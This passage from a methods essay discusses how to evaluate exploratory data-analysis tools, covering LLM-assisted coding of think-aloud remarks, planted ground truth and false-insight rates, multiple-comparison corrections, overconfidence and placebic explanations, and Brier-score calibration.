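*Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026) compared how two people and a language model classified 88 software engineering papers. When sorting the papers into 22 research problems, the two people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.62, and the model agreed with each of them at 0.64 to 0.80. On a simpler classification with three categories, the kappa was 0.68 between the two people and 0.59 to 0.68 between the model and each person. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) similarly found that sufficiently capable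 models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

The results were more mixed in *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (2026), which used a model to code more than 17,000 chatbot messages and related material. For the codes that applied to messages from people testing their chatbots, kappa was 0.89 between two humans but only 0.71 between the model and a human. The comparison may slightly understate the model's reliability, because the human check deliberately included more of the rare and difficult codes. But a single person verified the model's work, and people are more likely to accept a label if they see it before judging.

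None of these studies coded what people say about a chart. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* comes closer, since it tested seven models on transcripts of people reasoning aloud, but those people were solving set problems. Someone exploring gene data may say "these go up too", and without the video, neither a coder nor a model can tell from the transcript what "these" are.

Models may also be weakest on the remarks that matter most, such as half-formed hypotheses, which are harder to code than readings of a single value. In *Text Annotation via Inductive Coding* (2025), where coders made up their own labels, people did better than models on difficult sentences with abstract or subtle language, while models were steadier on easy ones. Newer models may have narrowed this gap. However, the people in that study hardly agreed with each other. Their Krippendorff's alpha (another statistic that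 corrects for chance) was only 0.2, so it is hard to say how good any of the coders were.

When people disagree this much, a model's agreement with them is a poor measure of its quality. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) therefore has an independent subject expert compare the codes from people and models without knowing the source of each. This method would work well for scoring domain value, because an expert without time to score hundreds of insights might still have time to settle the disputed ones.

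Instructions matter for models as well. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models* (2026), adding instructions to the prompt made the clearest difference to how well a model coded, while asking it to reason step by step had smaller or less consistent effects. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026) adds useful safeguards. Six models applied a fixed manual to every transcript and had to supply an exact quotation for each code, and three people separately coded 50 transcripts so that the models' results could be compared with theirs. The quotations let an evaluator quickly check that a participant said what the model attributes to her. Agreement among a majority of models is weaker protection than it seems, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

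When a study compares two tools, the evaluator should check the model's agreement with human coders separately for each tool. A model that scores long, fluent remarks too highly could have a high overall kappa and still favor whichever tool makes people more talkative. Rerunning the model would produce nearly the same biased scores.

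## Checking open-ended findings against planted truth

Coders who agree perfectly can still give full marks to a false finding, as the layered study's scoring rule allowed. With real data, this is often hard to avoid because there is no complete answer key.

An evaluator can check open-ended findings by making the data herself and building known facts into it (planted truth). Participants explore the data without set questions, and she compares what they report with the planted facts. She can then calculate the share of planted facts they found and the false-insight rate, which is the share of reported insights that are wrong.

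### From open contests to invented scenarios

Plaisant, Fekete and Grinstein (2008), in *Promoting Insight-Based Evaluation of Visualizations*, review three contests they helped run for the IEEE information visualization symposium from 2003 to 2005. The organizers supplied data, which teams explored with their own software before reporting their insights. The data were pairs of hierarchies in 2003, information visualization research papers in 2004, and technology companies in the United States in 2005. In 2003, the organizers suggested tasks but told teams they would probably find interesting facts that fit none of the tasks.

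On the 2004 entry form, the organizers asked teams to describe their process, supply an image and state the insight. They also suggested that every team look at one researcher, G. Robertson, to make results easier to compare. One team's software sorted the papers into five topics using their titles, references and keywords. Another team struggled with the keywords because authors had spelled "treemap" four different ways. There was no official list of topics for judging which grouping was better.

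Judges could compare how teams handled the same question, check whether their pictures supported their claims, and notice when one team missed something another had found. But they had no complete list of what the data contained, so they could not calculate what share of it a team had discovered, and they could find false claims only by checking each one themselves. They also could not tell whether a strong entry was due to the software or to unusually good analysts.

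*Benchmark Datasets, Tasks and Results*, by Fekete, Plaisant and Tafreshi, marks only one data set as including ground truth. It comes from a different contest, held in 2006 for visual analytics (the use of interactive displays to support analysis), and is a detective story told mostly through text documents. Judges of such a contest can check entries against a solution. The contest grew into the VAST Challenge, and according to the Visual Analytics Benchmarks Repository, most of its benchmarks now come with a solution, so other researchers can calculate accuracy too.

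An invented plot makes entries easier to score, but teams still bring their own software and skills. They also know somebody has hidden a plot, while a person exploring real data doesn't know whether there is anything to find and may mistake noise for a pattern.

### Why looking at many charts produces false findings

Zgraggen (2018), in *Towards Accessible Data Analysis*, gives the example of Jean, who works for a charity that sends new donors a different gift each year. Jean looks at ten charts, one for each year. In nine of them, about half of the new donors give again. In 2016, when the gift was a USB drive, noticeably more of them do, so he concludes that the drive encouraged people to give again. But Zgraggen had generated all ten charts from the same random process, so the gifts had no effect. A test of the 2016 data alone gives p = 0.028, which would normally count as significant.

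This is the multiple comparisons problem. Suppose an analyst has a 5% chance of mistaking noise for a pattern each time she looks at a chart. Her chance of making no mistake in 20 independent looks is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false finding is about 64%. For Jean's ten charts, that chance is about 40%.

Charts of the same data are rarely independent. *Multiple Testing, Multiple Comparisons* (2024) notes that without independence, the chance of at least one false positive in *m* tests can range from the error rate of a single test to *m* times that rate. For 20 looks with a 5% error rate each, the range is 5% to 100%, but the expected number of false findings is 20 × 0.05 = 1 either way. The 5% rate is a convention for formal tests. Nobody sets an error rate before glancing at a chart, and people may see patterns in noise much more than 5% of the time.

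Software can make this worse by making it quick to look at more charts. *VizRec* (2018), a paper on programs that recommend charts, points out that a program that searches without limit will eventually find an "interesting" chart even in random data. Its safest remedy is to test each recommended chart on an independent sample not used in the search.

### The 2018 experiment

*Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis* (Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) measured how often people report noise as insight when they explore synthetic data. Zgraggen's dissertation describes the experiment in detail. The 28 participants were students who had taken at least introductory statistics. Half explored data about customers of a fictional shopping website, and half data from a fictional sleep study. In each group, seven people got 300 records and seven got 1,000.

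The researchers generated new data for every participant. They paired the attributes at random and gave each pair a random correlation, leaving attributes from different pairs unrelated. The shopping data had 12 attributes, so 6 of the 66 possible pairs were truly related. The sleep data had 10 attributes, so 5 of the 45 possible pairs were.

After a 15-minute tutorial using different data, participants had up to 15 minutes to explore with bar charts and heat maps. Their instructions described the data as a small but representative sample and asked them to write down "any reliable observations". They thought aloud while a device tracked their eyes. Afterward, each participant watched the recording with the experimenter and explained what they had been comparing at each step.

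The researchers discarded six remarks for reasons such as relying on outside knowledge, only reading off numbers, or misreading the display, which left 155 insights. They could check about 70% of these directly against the model that had generated the data. For example, if someone said that age and spending were correlated, the researchers only had to check whether the model paired those two attributes. To test the remaining claims, such as "the average age of people in the Southwest is between 35 and 40", they generated 100 million records from the same model and checked each claim against them.

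Multiplying the reported averages per participant by 28 gives these totals:

| What the participant claimed | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| There is a relationship or difference | 28 | 91 |
| There is none | 35 | 1 |

Of the 155 insights, 92 (59%) were false. The published figure of "over 60%" is the average of the participants' individual error rates, 62.5%. More than half of the correct insights were claims that something was absent, which were fairly likely to be correct because roughly nine in ten pairs in the data were unrelated. About three-quarters of the claims that something was present were false.

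Zgraggen warns that the error rate could vary greatly with other users, tools and data, and should be read as anecdotal. In real data about customers or patients, many more attributes are probably related, so a guess would be right more often. The participants also did not know how noisy their data were and had no particular reason to be careful. Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) gave participants such a reason in *Odds and Insights*, an online study that rewarded cautious decisions. These participants still controlled false discoveries less well than a standard statistical procedure, but some uncertainty displays led to fewer false discoveries than making no correction.

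### Turning remarks into tests

Zgraggen and colleagues then asked whether statistical tests could have caught the false insights. They sorted the insights into five classes: claims about an average, a variance, the shape of a distribution, a correlation or a ranking. Each class had its own test.

One participant wrote, for example, that people over 55 seem to sleep less, on average, than younger people. The matching null hypothesis is that the two groups sleep the same amount on average. To test it, a program shuffles people between the groups many times and records the difference in average sleep after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the one in the data.

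Some remarks were harder to translate. "Most purchases/month: 30-35 year olds" could be a claim about a ranking or an average. In the recording, the participant looked back and forth between the ages of frequent buyers and those of all customers, and she later explained that she was looking for changes in the distribution. The researchers therefore coded the remark as a claim about shape. Zgraggen did most of the coding and revised it with his co-authors. When a remark remained ambiguous, they chose an interpretation that the test was more likely to support.

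They tested the claims in three ways:

- on the data the participant had explored, correcting only for the insights that participant had reported
- on new data generated from the same model
- on the explored data again, but correcting for every comparison the participant had made, including those that led to no insight

The researchers counted the unreported comparisons using the recordings, the eye tracking and the participants' explanations. They found 620, or about 22 per person, whereas the number of reported insights was between five and six per person.

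The correction was the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those that pass. It ranks all *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank *k* whose p-value is no greater than 0.05 × *k*/*m*. Every finding up to that rank passes. Jean made ten comparisons. If the other nine had large p-values, his finding would have needed a p-value of 0.005 or less to pass, and its p-value was 0.028.

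With the first method, an average of 11% of the claims that passed were false. With the other two, the averages were 4.6% and 6.2%, close to the procedure's 5% target. The researchers conclude that counting every comparison can work about as well as collecting new data.

The mathematical argument for counting every comparison is stronger evidence than this result. The 11% has a standard error of about 4.5 percentage points, so a true rate of 5% would not be very surprising. Most of the improvement came from testing the claims at all. Even with the incomplete correction, the false share of positive claims fell from an average of 74% to 11%, so most of the false insights would have failed a test on the same data that prompted them. Participants seem mainly to have mistaken small differences for real ones, and Jean's subtler mistake accounts for less of the error.

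### Can anyone count every comparison?

The correction depends on what someone counts as a comparison. *Why multiple hypothesis test corrections provide poor control of false positives* (2021) objects that researchers can choose which tests to correct together, and often do so by custom rather than principle. Someone exploring a heat map might compare dozens of cells in a few seconds. A coder who records this as one comparison will apply a milder correction than a coder who records ten. Neither coder can see comparisons the participant made unconsciously.

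According to *VizRec*, standard corrections require a set of tests fixed independently of the data, but people who explore choose their next chart after seeing the last one. The procedure's guarantee also applies to the full set of comparisons that pass, and may not hold for the subset that participants report. The rates of about 5% are therefore encouraging, but they don't prove that the correction would work as well with another tool.

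Reconstructing a session from eye movements is too much work for everyday use. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) proposes that the software keep track of the tests users make implicitly. Zgraggen describes a program that does this. If a user filters a chart of how many people believe in aliens to show only people who watch films on DVD, the program treats this as a comparison with everyone and displays a p-value. A gauge shows how much of the user's allowance for false discoveries is left.

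But the program often has to guess what the user is comparing. In a preliminary test, a simple classifier that used participants' spoken words predicted the class of an insight correctly 68% of the time. An evaluator who has planted the truth can score what people report without solving this problem, because she can check each claim directly.

### Two users and eight planted facts

Suppose an evaluator plants 8 facts in a data set. Ana reports 12 insights, of which 5 are true, and Ben reports 5, of which 4 are true. Each true insight matches a different planted fact.

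| Measure | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Insights reported | 12 | 5 |
| Share of planted facts found | 5/8 = 62.5% | 4/8 = 50% |
| False-insight rate | 7/12 = 58% | 1/5 = 20% |

Ana had more insights and found a larger share of the planted facts, but Ben made far fewer mistakes. Who did better overall depends on how much mistakes matter. If a true insight adds *v* to a person's score and a false one subtracts *c*, Ana scores 5*v* − 7*c* and Ben scores 4*v* − *c*. Ana scores higher only if *v* is more than 6*c*. That might be true for someone looking for security threats, where missing one could be disastrous and a false alarm takes a few minutes to dismiss. It probably isn't true for a biologist who would spend a month following up each claim.

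Either rate can mislead on its own. Someone who claimed that all 66 pairs of attributes in the shopping data were related would find all six planted relationships, but would have a false-insight rate of 91%. Someone who reported only one obvious fact would have a false-insight rate of zero.

Zgraggen and colleagues measured errors in what people reported, not the share of planted relationships they found. That share must have been low, since the 28 data sets contained 154 planted relationships and participants made only 28 true positive claims. Some relationships may have been too weak to see, because a correlation chosen at random can be close to zero. Evaluators who want to measure this share should therefore check beforehand that each planted fact is strong enough to see.

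### Are planted facts a fair test?

A correlation between two invented attributes is not much like the discovery that deleting a viral gene changes the immune response. The 2018 experiment excluded insights that drew on prior knowledge, although such knowledge often makes a finding valuable. It therefore measured whether people could tell a pattern from noise, but not whether they would recognize an important one. A scenario such as the 2006 detective story is richer, but it is still limited to facts that an author thought of. A poor result with planted facts is probably more informative than a good one. If a tool's users often mistake noise for patterns in a simple table, there is little reason to expect them to do better with messier data, whereas success with simple facts may not carry over to real research.

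Participants may also find something true that nobody planted. This was not a serious problem in 2018, because the researchers had a complete model of the data and could generate enough records to check almost any claim about them. But an evaluator who plants a few facts in real data to make the test more realistic doesn't know everything that is true of the data. She should put unplanted findings in a separate category and check them before calling them false. If three of Ana's seven "false" insights turned out to be true, her false-insight rate would fall from 58% to 33%, while the share of planted facts she found would stay the same. The same problem can arise with neural networks that have planted mechanisms, since training may produce others.

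Whether a claim is true can also depend on whether it describes the data or the population the data came from. If women in a sample of 300 people sleep slightly longer than men, a participant who says so is right about the sample, even if the difference is due to chance. The 2018 instructions made it fairly clear that participants should draw conclusions about people in general. But a manager with a company's complete sales records for a year might want to know about just this kind of difference in the records themselves. The evaluator has to tell participants which kind of claim she will score.

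The most important objection is that exploration is supposed to produce hypotheses, not conclusions. The statistician John Tukey, who made exploratory data analysis popular, compared the explorer to a detective with hunches and left the verdict to a later, confirmatory stage. On this view, a false insight does no harm as long as someone tests it before acting on it. The 2018 results also look better on this view. About 24% of the positive claims were true, while someone who picked pairs of attributes at random and called them related would have been right only 9 to 11% of the time. The comparison is rough because not all the positive claims were about pairs. Still, a list of leads of which about a quarter are good could be very useful if they take little effort to check.

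Hullman and Gelman (2021), in *Designing for interactive exploratory data analysis requires theories of graphical inference*, reply that people draw conclusions while they explore, whether or not the software is designed for it. They see noticing a surprise as a rough check of a model. They also cite evidence that people who explore with such software often don't go on to confirm what they find. Many programs make this worse by showing averages by default, which hides how much the data vary.

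Hullman and Gelman also cite an opposing view from Oberauer and Lewandowsky, who argue that in discovery-oriented research a theory only suggests where to look, so failing to find an effect there doesn't count against the theory. Hullman and Gelman accept that no single standard may cover everything people do when they explore, but they still think it useful to treat exploration as inference because this leads to predictions that researchers can test.

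Their reply seems right about the 2018 experiment, where the instructions asked for reliable observations and only about a quarter of the participants mentioned wanting to verify an insight with a statistical test. False insights can also do harm before the confirmatory stage. One participant wrongly concluded that people who fall asleep faster sleep better, and spent the rest of her session looking for what affects how quickly people fall asleep. But it would be unfair to count a tentative guess the same as a firm conclusion when it turns out to be false. An evaluator can ask participants to label each remark as tentative or firm when they write it down, and report a false-insight rate for each kind.

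## Feeling informed and being informed

When a participant labels a finding as firm, the evaluator learns how sure the participant is, but not whether the finding is right. Many studies ask people for similar judgments, such as how much they have learned or whether a display helped them. The answers can differ from insight scores, though they are tempting substitutes because they take a minute to collect and need no coder. In the layered study by Gomez and colleagues, for example, the layouts differed much more clearly in people's ratings than in their performance.

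### Four things that are easy to confuse

Suppose a biologist spends an hour with the lupus data and says she has seen about 80% of what there is to see. This is her *perceived insight*, or how much she believes she has learned. She also says she is 90% sure that most genes are more active in patients than in healthy people. This is her *confidence* in one claim.

*Understanding* is harder to define. Ylikoski, in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, calls it an even more difficult notion than explanation, which philosophers have argued about for much longer. For evaluating a tool, a practical definition is that someone understands something if she can use what she has learned to answer new questions about it correctly. For instance, the biologist might predict which genes would be unusually active in a new patient, and an evaluator can check that prediction without asking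 whether she feels informed.

*Calibration* is the match between how sure people are of their claims and how often those claims are right. If the biologist is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the claims she is 90% sure of are right. She could be well calibrated without understanding much, as long as she knows she is mostly guessing. She could also understand the data well and still feel lost, perhaps because she has noticed how much she can't explain.

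### What the 2005 participants thought they had learned

The percentage estimates that Saraiya and colleagues collected during each session measure perceived insight. With Spotfire and GeneSpring, the two programs with the most features, these estimates kept rising after participants stopped reporting new insights.

Users' estimates of their own learning also differed between groups that had learned about the same amount. Spotfire and Clusterview users gained equivalent insight from the lupus data, but Spotfire users felt they had learned much more. On the time series, Spotfire and TimeSearcher users were nearly equal in the number and value of their insights, yet Spotfire users put their learning at 73% on average and TimeSearcher users at 53%.

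These comparisons are weak evidence because only two people used each tool on each data set. A single Spotfire user answering 40 points higher would be enough to produce the gap between 73% and 53%. But the pattern is consistent across the two data sets, and the participants' comments suggest a reason for it. Spotfire users had looked at the data in several kinds of chart and felt they had not missed anything, while Clusterview users had only a heat map and suspected they were missing something.

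Saraiya and colleagues also suggest that users may have estimated their own insight fairly accurately, which would count against concluding that a program with many features makes people overconfident. Across the five tools, users' final estimates looked similar to the total domain value of their insights, and Spotfire came first on both. The curves of estimated and actual insight also had similar shapes for two of the three data sets. People who used HCE on the virus data, where it worked best, correctly felt they had learned much more than those who used it on the other data sets.

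The late rise in confidence may also have been justified. A participant's estimate is the insight she has gained divided by the insight she thinks is available. If she has made 8 findings and guesses that 16 are possible, she answers 50%. If she then spends another 20 minutes looking at the data in other charts, finds nothing new, and lowers her guess to 10, her answer should rise to 80%. She may also have used those 20 minutes to check her earlier findings, which would make her more confident in them without adding to the count. Saraiya and colleagues noticed that Spotfire users became more confident when they could confirm a finding in a second view.

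Alternatively, people asked the same question every 10 to 15 minutes may feel that their estimates should rise. GeneSpring sessions lasted about twice as long as Clusterview sessions, so GeneSpring users had more opportunities to raise theirs.

The study can't show which explanation is right, because nobody knew how much insight the data contained. If the Spotfire users had seen nearly everything, then the Clusterview users had too and were underconfident, but if there was much more to find, the Spotfire users were overconfident. An evaluator who planted facts in the data could compare each participant's estimate with the share of those facts the participant found.

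Estimates of learning also varied with people's backgrounds. Novices in biology gave higher estimates and software developers gave lower ones, though the groups had gained similar amounts of insight. Saraiya and colleagues call the novices overconfident and the developers skeptical. But the novices may really have learned more, since more of the same findings would have been new to them.

### Confidence as part of a tool's value

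Some researchers see confidence as one of the benefits a visualization should provide. In his 2014 paper on value-driven evaluation, Stasko writes the value of a visualization as

*V* = *T* + *I* + *E* + *C*

Here *T* is the time a visualization saves in answering a variety of questions, *I* is the insights and insightful questions it prompts, *E* is how well it conveys the overall essence of the data, and *C* is the confidence, knowledge and trust it generates about the data and their context. Stasko says the equation is only descriptive, and he gives no units or weights.

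The best argument for including confidence is that people rarely act on a finding they don't trust. A biologist who half believes that a group of genes matters may never run the experiment that would confirm it. If a tool also lets her look at the group in several ways and rule out an error in the data, it gives her a reason to trust the finding.

Stasko's own example supports this. He and his students built CiteVis, which shows citations among papers from a visualization conference. At first it crashed on certain interactions, which led them to missing papers and faulty values. They also saw papers that apparently cited later papers. Finding such errors gave them good reason to trust the data more.

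In this example, though, confidence was valuable because it followed from a check that the data could have failed. A smooth, attractive display of the uncorrected data might have made people just as confident. The equation adds *C* to the total whether or not the confidence is justified, so if an evaluator measured *C* by asking people how sure they felt, a tool could score higher by making them surer of false claims.

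*A Heuristic Approach to Value-Driven Evaluation of Visualizations* (Wall, Agnihotri, Stasko and colleagues, 2018) turned the equation into a questionnaire with 21 statements. People who know about visualization rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The score for each of the four components is the average of its ratings, and the overall score is the average of the component scores.

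They tried it with 15 visualization experts, who rated three interactive displays of data about American colleges. Students had made the displays for a course. Display A combined a map with a chart that draws each college as a line across several scales, display B combined a scatterplot with extensive filters, and display C grouped colleges into bubbles beside a scatterplot.

| Average rating | A | B | C |
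|---|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 4.67 | 5.30 | 3.96 |
| Confidence component | 4.7 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Would highlight problems in the data | 4.07 | 3.33 | 3.29 |

The overall ranking matched the instructors' grades. Eleven of the 15 experts rated B highest, and nobody rated it lowest. On average, an expert's ratings of a display had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.75 with the group's average ratings, and Wall and colleagues estimate that five raters would be enough for consistent results. They present the questionnaire as an inexpensive complement to other methods and acknowledge that they have not formally validated it. Several experts were skeptical of it, even though they were fairly confident in their individual ratings (3.22 on average, on a scale from 1 to 4).

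A developer who wants quick advice could get a lot from this for little effort. The statement about problems in the data seems especially useful. Some experts noted that display A showed missing values as zeros, while display B's scatterplot left them out. Someone using B might trust the data more because she couldn't see what was wrong with them. Yet B scored slightly higher than A on the confidence component because its ratings on the other statements were better.

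The questionnaire records what experts think of a display's potential, but nobody checks what they learned about colleges. One of the statements they rate is that the visualization avoids misleading representations, but raters misled by the display are the least likely to notice. Agreement among raters doesn't solve this, since the display could mislead all of them.

An early draft of Wall and colleagues' statement about data quality said that the visualization highlights potential problems in the data. Raters who saw no problems couldn't tell whether the visualization had failed to show them or the data had none, so the researchers reworded the statement to describe what would happen if there were problems. Raters can answer the new version more easily, but only by guessing. An evaluator could instead duplicate some records, delete others, and see whether raters notice.

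An evaluator generally can't tell from a confidence rating whether the confidence is warranted, because warranted and unwarranted confidence feel the same to the person giving the rating. The evaluator needs other evidence about whether the person is right.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people have used a zipper thousands of times and would say they know how it works, until someone asks them to explain it. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure:

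1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of the items work.
4. They answered a question about each item that required a grasp of its mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
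5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

Rozenblit and Keil asked people to rate their understanding of a mechanism before and after trying to explain it. In several variations of this procedure, people gave lower ratings afterward.

A drop in ratings doesn't prove that people were overconfident at first. They may have become more modest after a hard writing task, or started to use the scale more strictly. But general modesty alone should have lowered ratings about equally for all topics, and the drop was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as national capitals, the plots of movies, or procedures such as cooking pasta.

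One likely cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that English blurs this distinction. Someone who holds a phone next to a wireless speaker and asks "How does this work?" usually wants to know which button to press, not how radio waves work. Similarly, *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* attributes the illusion to people's mistaken assumption that if they understand what they can observe, they also understand the underlying mechanism.

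Exploratory tools probably encourage people to confuse feeling informed with being informed. After an hour with a tool, a user can filter the data, find a gene and bring up its details, and she may mistake this fluency for knowledge of biology. She also has the answers in front of her, and *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* says that people may believe they "know" whatever they can easily get from an outside source such as a search engine. A user could treat an open data browser the same way, so an evaluator should close the program before asking what she has learned.

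Training in a subject doesn't always prevent the illusion, which researchers have reported in expert adults as well as in novices and children. In *The Feasibility of Folk Science*, Keil (2010) writes that laypeople's understanding of how the world works is coarse, full of gaps and often inconsistent, and that most people overestimate it. He adds that, according to recent views, professional scientists may not be so different.

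Scientists can have gaps in their knowledge without being under an illusion. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, argues that scientific explanations are always incomplete because the world is too complex for anyone to know every cause, but that scientists who try to falsify their explanations stay aware that these are provisional. He recommends preregistration, in which researchers record their predictions and planned analysis before seeing the results, and formal models, which require them to state exactly what they mean. This seems right, and it also applies to users of a tool. Users who write down what they expect to see in new data can find out that their explanation is wrong, which they can't do by only rating their understanding.

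An evaluator can borrow Rozenblit and Keil's procedure by having participants rate their understanding of a finding, explain the finding step by step, and then rate their understanding again. A large drop would suggest that the first rating was inflated. The second rating still measures only how well participants feel they understand, so the evaluator should also ask a question that they can answer correctly only if they understand the mechanism.

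### Explanations without content

People may also feel they understand something better merely because someone has offered them an explanation. In an experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked 120 people who were about to use a library's copying machine for permission to go first. Some got no reason, some got a real reason (the researcher was in a rush), and some got an empty one (the researcher had to make copies). When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of the people who got no reason agreed, compared with 94% of those who got the real reason and 93% of those who got the empty one.

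Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in software. They asked 30 people with a background in information technology to use a mock-up of a meal recommendation app to plan a diet for an imaginary mother who wants to lose weight and dislikes salad. They randomly assigned ten people to each of three versions of the app. The first gave no explanations. The second gave "placebic" explanations with no real content, for example that the app needed the mother's details because they were necessary for the algorithm. The third explained that the algorithm used these details to work out calorie and nutritional needs, and showed how certain the system was of each recommendation.

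The table shows how many of the ten people in each group agreed or strongly agreed with two statements, and how many chose the salad that the app recommended for lunch.

| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| I trust the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| I feel I have understood how the algorithm processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

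The people with empty explanations had almost no information about how the algorithm worked, yet eight of the ten felt they had understood it. Eiband and colleagues run no significance tests because the groups were so small. A difference between nine people in one group of ten and two in another would be unusual by chance (p is about 0.006 by Fisher's exact test), although the questionnaire had several other items and this is one of the largest differences. The study is less informative about whether empty explanations work as well as real ones, because with ten people per group it could easily have missed a fairly large difference.

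The placebic version gave no real reason for the recommendation, but it contained a promise that participants would reach the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm." Several participants mentioned this promise when they explained their choice of lunch. Some of the effect on their choices may therefore have come from the promise and not from the feeling of having received an explanation.

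Other experiments suggest that poor explanations can make people trust a system less. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, showed people an image classifier with explanations that made more or less sense to a human. Participants significantly underestimated the system's accuracy when the explanations made little sense. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, had people guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest with help from an AI. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none, although the researchers had expected that such explanations might create unwarranted trust.

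These results may be compatible, since some of the explanations were easier to check than others. Someone looking at an image can see that an explanation highlights the wrong part of it, and many people have their own opinion about a song, but the users of the diet app had no way to check how it calculated anything. If that explains the difference, explanations without content should be most persuasive when people explore something they know little about, which is also when they most need a tool. None of these studies tested this by varying how easily people could check the explanation within one experiment.

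Eiband and colleagues recommend that future studies compare real explanations with both placebic explanations and no explanation. Otherwise an evaluator can't tell whether people responded to an explanation's content or only to its presence.

### A trial of AI coding tools

The participants in these experiments knew little about what they were judging, but experienced professionals can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools.

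Before they started, the developers predicted on average that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%. Afterward, they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (95% confidence interval: about 2% to 39% longer).

This trial measured speed, and a person can take longer on a task but learn more from it. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about self-estimates, because people should find it easier to judge how long a task takes than how well they understand something. The developers did each task only once, so they couldn't compare the time it took with and without AI. Someone who explores a data set with one tool likewise doesn't know what she would have found with another.

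The slowdown may not apply to newer tools. METR started a follow-up later in 2025, and its estimates, published in February 2026, suggested a speedup. But they were uncertain and probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and some held back the tasks where they expected it to help most. If developers now save about 20% of their time, their old estimate has become accurate, but this would not show that their judgment has improved. The tools could have changed while the feeling of being helped stayed the same.

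### Scoring confidence against accuracy

An evaluator can ask participants how likely each of their claims is to be true, as a percentage, and then check the claims, rather than rely on general impressions. Suppose Carla and Dan each make ten claims about a data set with planted facts, and each is right about six. Carla says she is 90% sure of every claim, and Dan says he is 65% sure.

The simplest measure of calibration is average confidence minus accuracy. This is 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points for Carla and 65 − 60 = 5 for Dan, so both are overconfident.

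The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, penalizes each claim separately:

Brier score = average of (*c* − *o*)²

Here *c* is the stated confidence as a number from 0 to 1, and *o* is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Carla's six true claims each add (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to her total, and her four false ones each add 0.9² = 0.81. Her score is the average, (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81)/10 = 0.33. Dan's true claims add 0.1225 each and his false ones 0.4225, so his score is about 0.24.

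Someone who assigns 50% to every claim scores 0.25 regardless of what she knows. Carla scores worse than this even though most of her claims are true, and Dan scores only slightly better.

When a person gives the same confidence *c* to every claim and a share *a* of them are true, the score splits into two parts:

Brier score = (*c* − *a*)² + *a*(1 − *a*)

The first part is the penalty for poor calibration, which is 0.09 for Carla and 0.0025 for Dan. The other part is 0.24 for both. Dan could remove his calibration penalty by saying 60%, but he would still score 0.24 because he would be giving his true and false claims the same confidence.

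A third participant, Eva, is also right about six of ten claims. She is 90% sure of five claims, all of them true, and 30% sure of the other five, one of which is true.

| | Claims right | Stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 6 of 10 | 90% | 30 points | 0.33 |
| Dan | 6 of 10 | 65% | 5 points | 0.24 |
| Eva | 6 of 10 | 90% on five, 30% on five | 0 points | 0.09 |

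Eva's score is much better because she can tell which of her claims to trust. This may be the most useful of the three skills for a researcher, who would know which findings to follow up first. The average gap doesn't measure this skill, and would also be zero for someone who said 60% about every claim. It also doesn't show the small errors in Eva's calibration, because her slight underconfidence about the first five claims cancels out her slight overconfidence about the rest.

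The Brier score also gives participants a reason to report their confidence honestly, which an ordinary rating scale does not. If a participant believes a claim has probability *p* of being true, their expected penalty for stating *c* is *p*(1 − *c*)² + (1 − *p*)*c*². This is smallest when *c* = *p*, so stating their true belief gives them the best expected score.

Ten claims are too few to judge one person's calibration precisely. If Carla's claims were independent and each really had a 90% chance of being true, she would get six or fewer right only about 1% of the time, so it is fairly safe to call her overconfident. Dan's gap of 5 points means very little, since the standard error of his accuracy is about 15 points. An evaluator would need nearly a hundred claims from him to reduce that error to 5 points. In practice, evaluators would have to combine the claims of everyone who used a tool,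 which can show whether users tend to be overconfident but not which of them are.

The evaluator also needs to know which claims are true. Without correctness scores, the students' confidence ratings in Rester and colleagues' anorexia study couldn't show whether anyone was well calibrated.

Participants can also improve their scores by choosing easy claims. Someone who reads ten values off a chart and says she is 99% sure of each will have a nearly perfect Brier score without having learned anything important. The evaluator should therefore report the number and value of the claims along with the score. Another option is to give everyone the same list of true and false statements after the session and ask how likely each is to be true. This makes the scores comparable, but the evaluator would again be deciding what was worth finding.

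## What studies of interpretability tools have measured

Someone who explores an attribution graph may come to understand the graph itself, the substitute model it represents, or the original language model. Researchers usually care about the original model, but questions about the graph are much easier to score.

### The graph, the substitute and the model

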